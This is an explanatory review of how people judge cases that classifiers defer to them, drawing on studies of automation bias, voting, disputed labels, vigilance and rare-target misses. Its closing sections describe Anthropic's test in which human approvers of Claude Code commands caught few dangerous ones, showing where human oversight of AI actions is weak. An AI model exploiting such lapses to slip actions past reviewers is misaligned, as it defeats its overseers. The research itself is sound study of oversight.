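Experts abstained somewhat more often in a much smaller test. In *AstroAlertBench*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked five astronomers to classify 15 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a telescope survey that looks for changes in the northern sky. Each alert came with three small images and some measurements. The astronomers could choose among five categories, such as "asteroid", "supernova" and "bogus" (an artefact of the instrument), or answer "Don't Know". They chose "Don't Know" for 8 of their 75 answers. Only 23 answers matched the reference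 label, which is 31 per cent of the total and 34 per cent of the 67 that named a category.

The second figure would be higher whichever cases the astronomers had skipped, because the first counts every "Don't Know" as wrong. Chen and colleagues take the increase as a sign that abstaining carried some information, but the increase alone doesn't show this. To find out whether the astronomers skipped the right cases, researchers would have to ask what they would have answered if forced. The sample is also tiny, with individual scores from 2 to 7 out of 15, and the paper's list of the alerts' categories adds up to 16.

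The paper contrasts the astronomers' caution with AI models that gave a definite answer on every alert. Those models had no "Don't Know" option, so their answers don't show how cautious they were. Tan and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because the four AI models they tested could answer "unsure", which they did in 9 of 5,600 answers.

The value of an "unsure" answer depends on what happens to the case next. Imagine 100 deferred cases. The reviewer feels sure about 70 and is right on 56 of them. If forced to choose on the other 30, the reviewer would be right on 15, for a total of 71. If the machine's label, which is right on 18 of those 30, stands whenever the reviewer is unsure, the total rises to 74. If someone gets more evidence, such as a second camera view, and judges 27 of the 30 correctly, the total is 83. Most of the possible gain comes from the extra evidence, and an organisation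 that offers an "unsure" option without follow-up misses that part of the gain.

### When several judgements are better than one

Organisations often ask several people and take the majority answer. This works well when each person is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. If five independent reviewers are each right 65 per cent of the time, the majority answer will be right 76 per cent of the time. On a case where each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority answer will be right 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one reviewer.

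Independence is the harder condition to meet on ambiguous cases. Reviewers' impressions vary partly because of the image, whose flaws are the same for everyone, and partly because of the person, whose attention or experience may differ. Write $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ for these two variances and $\Delta$ for the distance between the average impressions of guns and harmless objects. Averaging the impressions of $n$ reviewers shrinks only the personal part:

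$$d'_n = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_p^2/n}}.$$

If the two variances are equal and one reviewer has $d' = 1$, five reviewers together have a $d'$ of about 1.3, which raises accuracy from 69 to 74 per cent. Adding more reviewers could not raise it above 76 per cent. If all the variation came from the reviewers, five would reach 87 per cent.

Real groups seem closer to the first of these cases. In the DeepMind study, single raters were right 75 per cent of the time and votes of five or six raters 81 per cent, whereas five raters with independent errors would have reached about 90 per cent. The astronomers gained nothing from voting. At least three of them agreed on the reference label for 4 of the 15 alerts and on a different label for another 4, and they reached no majority on the remaining 7. The dermatologists' 29.6 per cent on difficult pictures already came from majority votes.

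Disagreement between reviewers is still a useful warning that their judgments may be wrong. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, grouped skin cases by how many dermatologists on a panel of three agreed. Dermatologists included the reference diagnosis in their top three 91.5 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous, 74.6 per cent when two of the three agreed, and 61.6 per cent when none did. A second reviewer's opinion may therefore be more useful for identifying cases that need a biopsy or another photograph than as an extra vote.

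### When the reference label is itself in dispute

All these accuracy figures measure how often people's judgments match a reference label, and some reference labels are much more reliable than others. Tan and colleagues knew which images were synthetic because they had generated them. Chen and colleagues took their labels from a dataset built for an automated classifier, and they expect experts to disagree with such labels on hard images. Alipour and colleagues treated the last moderator's action as correct. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average 51 days' more experience, which is weak evidence that the colleague was wrong.

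The reference label is often the majority opinion. Suppose competent reviewers split 70 to 30 on whether a certain kind of comment is toxic. A reviewer from the same group will be marked wrong 30 per cent of the time against the majority label, and 42 per cent of the time against the label of one randomly chosen colleague. As the split approaches 50 to 50, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point about tests in medicine. The majority also depends on who is in the group. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* notes that its "contested" comments are the ones that one pool of raters disagreed about, and that another community might dispute different ones.

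One remedy is to keep the spread of opinions as the reference, as Peterson and colleagues did. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) does the same for medical images, because one picture of a skin lesion can support several plausible diagnoses. A simpler remedy is to report the catch rate separately for firm and disputed labels. Suppose a band contains 300 machine labels counted as wrong, of which 200 are plainly wrong and 100 differ from a narrow majority. A reviewer who corrects 180 of the first group and 50 of the second has an overall catch rate of 77 per cent. That figure understates how well the reviewer finds real mistakes, because it combines a 90 per cent catch rate on the plain errors with 50 per cent on the disputed labels, the rate expected from chance.

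## Does seeing the machine's label change the reviewer's judgement?

A reviewer who confirms a classifier's decision usually sees its label first. Seeing the label can lead the reviewer to repeat the classifier's mistake or, when the label is right, keep the reviewer from making one. People's accuracy when judging cases on their own therefore does not reliably predict how many errors they will correct when confirming a classifier's labels.

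### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists first described automation bias in aircraft cockpits, and they distinguish two forms. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when a school official reports a gun because software labelled a clarinet as one. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute both to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching for information themselves. They had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays, work through scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error.

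Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 students, half of whom had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments outperformed those who also had the computer.

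*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from the same line of research, found that people with an automated aid did modestly better than people without one when the aid worked properly, but worse when it failed to flag a problem. The researchers could rule out general carelessness as the cause of the missed events because they compared responses to the same events with and without the aid.

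Reviewers can make both errors on deferred cases. A reviewer may accept a wrong label on an ambiguous image, or study the object the software outlined and overlook a second one beside it.

### Why people follow a label

One explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own estimate toward it, even if they have good reason to ignore it. Another is that people who already have an answer may save effort by looking less carefully for evidence against it.

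Eye tracking provides some evidence for saved effort. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. They also looked less often and for less time on these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they coped better with false alarms. This makes sense, because a reader can check a flagged spot quickly but has to search the whole image to find an unflagged one. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of images with many AI errors.

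A third explanation is that people are giving reasonable weight to a source that is usually right. If the source is accurate enough, looking less closely is a sensible way to save time. This explanation applies to human advice as well as machine advice, which fits another experiment that Sánchez describes. Physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

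The right weight for a label depends on its accuracy and on the strength of the reviewer's own evidence. Suppose that the classifier is right with probability $a$ for guns and harmless objects alike, and that its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. When the label is "gun", the reviewer should update their own odds as follows:

$$\text{odds of a gun with the label} = \text{odds without it} \times \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

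If a "gun" label is right 80 per cent of the time, it multiplies the odds of a gun by four. A reviewer looking at a blur might think it three times as likely to be harmless as to be a gun, which puts the odds of a gun at 1:3. The label raises them to 4:3, so the reviewer should accept it. A reviewer who can make out the keys of a clarinet might put the odds at 1:19. The label raises them only to 4:19, so the reviewer should overturn it.

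The same reasoning gives the best catch rate that a reviewer could have without losing accuracy overall. In the signal detection model of the previous section, a label should move the reviewer's criterion by

$$\frac{\ln\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)}{d'}$$

standard deviations, so the weaker the reviewer's sensitivity $d'$, the larger the shift. The table shows the results for a reviewer who gives each label exactly the right weight, with guns and harmless objects equally common and both errors equally bad.

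| Label's accuracy | Reviewer's $d'$ | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label shown | 1 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 60% | 1 | 54% | 18% | 71% |
| 90% | 1 | 4% | under 1% | 90% |
| No label shown | 2 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 60% | 2 | 79% | 11% | 85% |
| 90% | 2 | 46% | 2% | 93% |

A reviewer with weak evidence and a 90 per cent accurate label should correct only about one wrong label in 25. A low catch rate therefore does not prove that a reviewer is biased. But an organisation that hired this reviewer to catch errors would get very little benefit, even if the reviewer was rational.

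Labels in the ambiguous band are much less accurate than the classifier's labels in general, and a reviewer may not allow for this. Suppose the reviewer with $d' = 1$ knows that the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time overall and trusts its ambiguous labels just as much, although only 60 per cent of them are right. The reviewer's final accuracy is then about 62 per cent, compared with 69 per cent without the labels. The reviewer should give the labels even less weight if the classifier tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewer.

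### Radiologists with a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for findings in breast images. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, choosing its suggestions themselves and giving it a realistic interface with a heatmap as a kind of explanation. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

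| Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Dratsch called this "surprising" in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the announcement from RSNA, the society that published the research.

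We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap the suggestions caused. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without the AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest, but that is unlikely to account for a drop of 60 percentage points. There is also more direct evidence that the suggestions mattered. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists were biased toward it more strongly than either of the other groups.

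The radiologists also disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions. The inexperienced group caught about 20 per cent of the wrong labels and spoiled about 20 per cent of the right ones. By the break-even formula for review, they would improve on a classifier only if it was right less than 49 per cent of the time. For the very experienced group, the limit was about 72 per cent. The suggestions in the second set were right 70 per cent of the time. If the rates in the table apply to that set, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62 per cent of it and the very experienced on about 71 per cent. The inexperienced group would then have done better by accepting every suggestion, and the very experienced group would have only just improved on the fake AI.

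Sánchez objects that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the same caution from the researchers behind a later six-reader experiment, in which the AI was also wrong 30 per cent of the time. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the figures to ordinary screening, where a radiologist sees every image. It is weaker for deferred cases, where errors are far more common (about 40 per cent of labels were wrong in the Google DeepMind study).

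A more serious limitation here is that the simulated system gave its wrong suggestions without any warning, whereas a reviewer of deferred cases usually knows that the classifier had low confidence.

### Hiding the label from the reviewer

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the effects of that warning and the label separately. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which heat or wind often sets off when no animal is in view. A classifier decided whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred those with scores in a middle band to human reviewers.

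The researchers recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 deferred photographs to judge. For a quarter of the photographs, people saw only a message that the AI had deferred; for another quarter, only the AI's label; for another, both; and for the rest, neither. The researchers rotated the photographs among these conditions and chose them so that the classifier was right on exactly half.

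| | Label hidden | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56.5% correct |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

(The right-hand column is calculated from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.) People did best when they knew the AI had deferred but did not know its label. Across the conditions, telling people about the deferral raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, and showing them the label lowered it by 2.4.

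The wrong labels caused the harm. When people saw a wrong label with no mention of deferral, they were right 41.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent in the other conditions. Compared with seeing neither message, a wrong label alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 points and a right label alone raised it by 5.1.

People seem to have given right and wrong labels about the same weight. The wrong labels probably changed more judgements because people disagreed with more of them to begin with, an explanation Bondi and colleagues also give. Without any message, people disagreed with the classifier in about 34 per cent of judgements on the photographs it had right, and about 51 per cent on those it had wrong. Seeing the label reversed roughly 15 per cent of the first group of disagreements and 17 per cent of the second.

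We can use the same figures to estimate when showing the label would help. If the classifier is right on a share $s$ of the deferred cases, showing its label adds 5.1 points on that share and takes away 8.7 on the rest, so it improves accuracy only when

$$s > \frac{8.7}{8.7 + 5.1} \approx 0.63.$$

In the full test set of about 150,000 photographs, the classifier was right on 57.7 per cent of the photographs it deferred. Showing people its labels would also have lowered their accuracy on these photographs, but by less than a percentage point. This estimate assumes that labels have the same effect in the full set as in the experiment, and it applies to labels shown without any mention of deferral.

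The results fit the idea that people rely on a label more when their own evidence is weak. Seeing the label raised agreement with the classifier by 11.6 percentage points when people were unsure of their judgement, but by only 4.5 points when they were confident. That pattern would be reasonable if the labels were useful, but they were no more accurate than chance, so participants should have given them no weight. Participants had no way to know this, because the AI had been right in nine of their ten practice examples and nobody told them that it had deferred all 80 of the test photographs.

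The bottom row of the table applies to organisations that already tell reviewers why a case has come to them. In that row, hiding the label improved results by about 3 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message about deferral led people to expect a hard photograph and concentrate more, but they did not record response times, so this is a guess. They also warn that the results probably won't carry over unchanged to other datasets or to experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the label affected them somewhat differently.

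### When the deferral itself misleads

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a study of 259 American clinicians, found that a message saying the AI has deferred can also do harm. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination of the three, and each has its own treatment, so the clinicians had three decisions to make for each patient.

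Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six more with it. The AI scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, they replaced the incorrect scores with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. A real system would sometimes defer unnecessarily, so they also withheld a few correct scores, which accounted for about 11 per cent of the deferrals.

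The results below cover only the decisions that the researchers had marked for deferral, nearly all of which the AI had got wrong.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It prevented almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Among 100 patients who needed a given treatment, clinicians working alone would miss 31 and clinicians who saw the deferral message would miss 42, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy was 62 per cent for clinicians working alone and 55 per cent for those who saw the message, but this difference was not statistically significant and could be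 due to chance.

The rates in the table imply that $d'$, clinicians' ability to tell patients who needed a treatment from those who did not, fell from about 0.75 without AI to about 0.43 with the deferral message. If the message had simply made clinicians more reluctant to treat, they would also have given fewer unneeded treatments, but they did not.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it did not. Or the scores that remained on the screen may have drawn their attention away from the missing one. For example, if the AI rates heart failure as likely and correctly defers on pneumonia, a clinician may treat the heart failure, give too little thought to pneumonia, and miss it.

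This may explain why the deferral message helped in the wildlife experiment and not in the hospital one. The wildlife classifier deferred the only decision people had to make, so there was no other output to distract them. The baselines also differed, because the wildlife participants knew about the AI even when they saw no message from it, whereas the clinicians treated their first three patients before learning there was an AI. That order weakens the hospital experiment, because practice or tiredness could have affected the later cases.

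The effect may also fade as people get used to such systems. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. Those who had used the software were also older and more likely to be physicians, either of which might explain the difference.

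### When people reject correct labels

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people read short accounts of experiences such as a car accident or an operation. About half the accounts contained lies. Each account appeared with a fictitious AI lie detector's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and people gave their own verdict on the same scale. The AI was right 89 per cent of the time for one group and 54 per cent for the other, and each group knew its AI's accuracy.

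The more confident the accurate AI was, the further people moved away from its verdict, although the researchers had predicted that they would stay closer to it. This was especially true when the verdict was "lie". On average, people moved "lie" verdicts 19 points toward "true" and "true" verdicts only 5 points toward "lie".

Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured disagreement. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered +5 would be 10 points away from a verdict of −5 and 50 points away from a verdict of −45. A larger distance from confident verdicts therefore doesn't prove that the AI's confidence made people disagree more. It also doesn't show how many verdicts people reversed, because moving from −45 to −20 still leaves the verdict as "lie". It is harder to explain in this way why the size of the movement, regardless of direction, grew with the AI's confidence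 for verdicts of "lie" but not for verdicts of "true".

People's changes made the accurate AI's output worse. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The accurate AI had an AUC of 0.90, and the people who saw its verdicts had 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, a difference too small to rule out chance.

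The paper describes an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) with a similar result. A lie-detecting algorithm was right 69 per cent of the time on its own, but when people could overrule it or adjust its verdicts, accuracy fell to about chance level.

Doctors may also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with the AI model GPT-4 and some without. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that physicians had dismissed correct advice that went against their first impressions, or had asked the model poor questions, but did not test either explanation.

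### What decides which way people err

People's reliance on a machine seems to depend on how good they think it is compared with themselves, and they can be wrong about both. In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, and they followed the AI too readily. In the lie-detection experiment, people rated their performance against the AI's from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better). Those whose AI was right 89 per cent of the time gave an average answer of 5.95, slightly favouring themselves, even though ordinary people detect lies no better than chance, according to research that Loconte and colleagues cite. The more highly people rated themselves, the further they tended to move from the AI's verdicts, although the correlation was modest (0.34).

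The label's influence may also depend on the kind of question. Loconte and colleagues cite Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022), who found that people conform more to an AI on objective tasks, such as counting dots, and more to other people on subjective ones, such as interpreting the emotion in an abstract picture. A reviewer may therefore defer too much to software that detects guns and too little to software that flags hateful comments, even if both are equally accurate.

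People may also reject a label because they dislike what follows from it. Calling someone a liar has unpleasant social consequences, and Loconte and colleagues think this made their participants more cautious. With a label of "gun", the pressure is to accept, because a school official who wrongly cancels an alert could be responsible for deaths. Accepting a doubtful label may then be a deliberate choice about which mistake is worse, and counting it as automation bias would be misleading.

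The machine's past performance also influences people, although the cases they remember may not be representative. Ten correct suggestions in a row made the simulated mammography system look better than it was. But Bondi and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Reviewers of deferred cases see a large share of the classifier's mistakes and few of its successes, so they may come to distrust it even if it is accurate overall, though some distrust is justified for the cases they review.

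How much each mistake lowers the reviewer's accuracy depends on how often the labels are right. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the reviewer with $d' = 1$ loses between 1 and 2 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring them completely, and about 9 by treating them as 90 per cent accurate. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, ignoring them lowers accuracy by about 21 points. Excessive trust is therefore the worse mistake when the classifier often gets the deferred cases wrong, and excessive distrust is worse when it would have got nearly all of them right.

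## What happens to attention when reviews are many and errors are rare?

A reviewer who approves hundreds of correct labels in a row may well approve the next wrong one too. Psychologists have found three separate effects that can occur in this situation. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on. The low-prevalence effect is a tendency to miss things because they are rare, and it can affect even a fresh, careful reviewer. Category drift is a change in what people count as part of a category once clear examples become rare.

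### Watching for something that seldom happens

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In his clock test, a person watched a pointer move round a blank dial in steps and reported the occasional double step. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, concludes from vigilance research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens on the display. She therefore argues that plants need automatic alarms for unlikely faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm system fails. Managers sometimes try to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

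Researchers have offered several explanations for the decrement. Sustained effort may tire people, or monotony may let their minds wander. People may also learn during the session how rare the signals are and become less willing to report one, in which case part of the decrement is the low-prevalence effect.

The half-hour limit applies most directly to someone supervising a stream of automated decisions. Having to answer a specific question about each deferred case should help a reviewer stay attentive, but clicking "approve" can become as automatic as copying numbers into a log.

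### Missing what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people were much worse at finding objects such as tools in cluttered images when those objects seldom appeared. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite experiments that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners, and others that found drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when these were rare. Untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of the images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

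A particular kind of target can also be rare even when targets overall are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game that imitates airport screening. Players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

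A reviewer can miss most rare targets without any lapse of attention. In the signal detection model, let $p$ be the share of cases that contain a gun, and suppose that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The criterion that gives the fewest errors is then

$$\frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)}{d'}$$

standard deviations above the neutral one. For $d' = 2$ and a prevalence of 1 per cent, that is 4.6 divided by 2, or 2.3. The average gun makes an impression only 1 standard deviation above the neutral point, so a gun has to look 1.3 standard deviations more gun-like than the average gun before the reviewer should report it. Only about 10 per cent of guns do.

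| Prevalence of guns | Guns detected | Harmless objects called guns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

Among 10,000 cases with 100 guns, this reviewer finds 10 guns, misses 90 and raises about five false alarms, for 95 errors in all. Someone who called everything harmless without looking would make 100 errors. With a neutral criterion, the reviewer would find 84 guns but raise about 1,570 false alarms. An employer who judges reviewers by their share of correct decisions therefore rewards a criterion that misses most of the guns.

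The best criterion changes if a miss is worse than a false alarm. If a missed gun is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly offsets the rarity of guns, and the neutral criterion is best again. The organisation then has to accept the 1,570 false alarms and reviewers who know that nearly every alarm they raise is false.

People also give up sooner when targets are rare, which adds to the misses. Becker and colleagues list several attempts to make people search more thoroughly that did not reduce the effect of rarity, including making them wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but left that effect as large as before. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results. Planting known targets among the real cases did help.

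Becker and colleagues also describe how the low-prevalence effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. The effect came back when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A school official reviewing a gun alert is in much the same position as people at this second step, because the software has already picked out the suspicious object. Pointing to the right place in the image may save search time, but it doesn't seem to protect the final decision from the effects of rarity.

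### How much is mind wandering?

The arithmetic shows that these misses can happen without inattention, but inattention may still cause many of them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

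People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for this, prevalence added little to most of their statistical models. They call this surprising, and they do not claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect, partly because the best models performed only slightly better than the others.

Other results also call for caution. The group with rare targets reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a T, but not clearly more on displays without one. That is odd, because nobody can know beforehand which displays contain a T. Perhaps finding the T made people more likely to say they had been concentrating, in which case some of the reports of mind wandering resulted from the miss. Mind wandering also made people slower to decide that there was no T, whereas low prevalence made them faster, so mind wandering can't be the reason people give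 up early.

### When the category stretches

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found people erring in the opposite direction. In the first of seven experiments, 21 students judged 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. These students began calling dots blue that they would not have called blue at the start. The same happened when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer borderline dots blue.

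People also broadened more complicated categories. As threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the last experiment, people acted as members of a research ethics board and rejected more of the ambiguous proposals as unethical ones became rare.

Rarity can make people either more reluctant or more willing to say yes. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) described this contradiction, and later work suggests that feedback helps to explain it. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, to identify blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Blasts made up half of the images at first and then a fifth. When people were told after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant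 to say "blast" as blasts became rarer. Without feedback, neither group's willingness to say "blast" changed significantly.

The experiment therefore reproduced the low-prevalence effect but not category drift. According to Lyu and colleagues, drift is reliable when a judgement has no clear standard, such as whether a dot is blue, but less consistent when the standard is somewhat clearer, such as whether two photographs show the same face. They place medical images between these two.

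If that is right, reviewers of contested content are more likely to drift in their judgments than reviewers of gun alerts. Suppose a platform automatically removes plainly hateful posts and sends moderators any other post with even a small chance of being hateful. Moderators will then see few clear examples of hate and many nearly harmless posts, and they will seldom find out whether a decision was right. They may gradually start to count milder posts as hateful and overturn more correct "harmless" labels. This extrapolates from judgments of dots, faces and research proposals, but a platform could check it by giving moderators the same set of old posts every few months.

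### A dangerous command among routine ones

The AI company Anthropic tested attention during repetitive approvals with users of Claude Code, its AI program for writing software. The program can run commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, as the company acknowledges, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the program's plans, which shows that they are willing to disagree with it. The comparison is weak evidence about alertness, though, because people may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

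The company's experiment is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier that Anthropic wanted to use in place of the prompts blocked 89 per cent.

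| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the two totals for blocked commands and the counts of 800 and 6, and the rest follow by subtraction. The bottom of the second column is the most relevant to human review. The classifier wrongly allowed 116 commands, and people blocked only six of them, or about 5 per cent. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

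People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more of the fast clickers.

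Rarity alone is unlikely to explain such low figures. It matters most when the evidence is weak, and these commands were clearly dangerous. A reviewer who discriminates very well ($d' = 4$) and aims to make the fewest errors should still detect about 80 per cent of targets at a prevalence of 1 per cent. The testers detected far fewer, even early in the session. Most of them probably did not read the command properly or did not understand what it would do.

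The study has limits. Anthropic built the classifier, ran the comparison and published it in an announcement promoting the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

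The results also don't transfer directly to ambiguous cases. Ambiguous commands would be harder to recognise as dangerous, so people might catch even fewer of them. But the testers saw a long run of routine prompts, which a system that defers only doubtful cases is supposed to avoid, so the study is better evidence against asking people to approve everything than against asking them about a few selected cases.

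### Mammograms when half show cancer

*How one block of trials influences the next* points out that cancer may be present in about 0.5 per cent of the images in a breast screening programme but is much more common among images referred to a radiologist after a suspicious first result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined how radiologists behave when cancer is common. They took 758 mammograms from screening at a Swedish hospital between 2010 and 2013. Half came from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and half from women who stayed healthy.

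Three radiologists read these mammograms, two for each image, and discussed any that either reader flagged. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The researchers compared both sets of decisions with those of the radiologists who had originally screened the women.

| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
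|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% |

Nobody told the readers how common cancer was. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed that it was more common than usual, and unconsciously became more willing to recall a woman. The AI partly reversed this shift, because its threshold for flagging came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With the AI's help, the readers recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They also missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. The average time for the two readings of a mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

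High prevalence probably does not fully explain the first change. The rates in the table imply that $d'$ was about 2.4 in the original screening but only about 1.3 in the study without AI, so more than the criterion had changed. The original radiologists were different people and, unlike the study's readers, knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported. The readers' decisions had no consequences for anyone, so a false alarm did no harm. Two of the three readers also co-wrote the paper, which makes it harder to rule out that they had expectations about the result.

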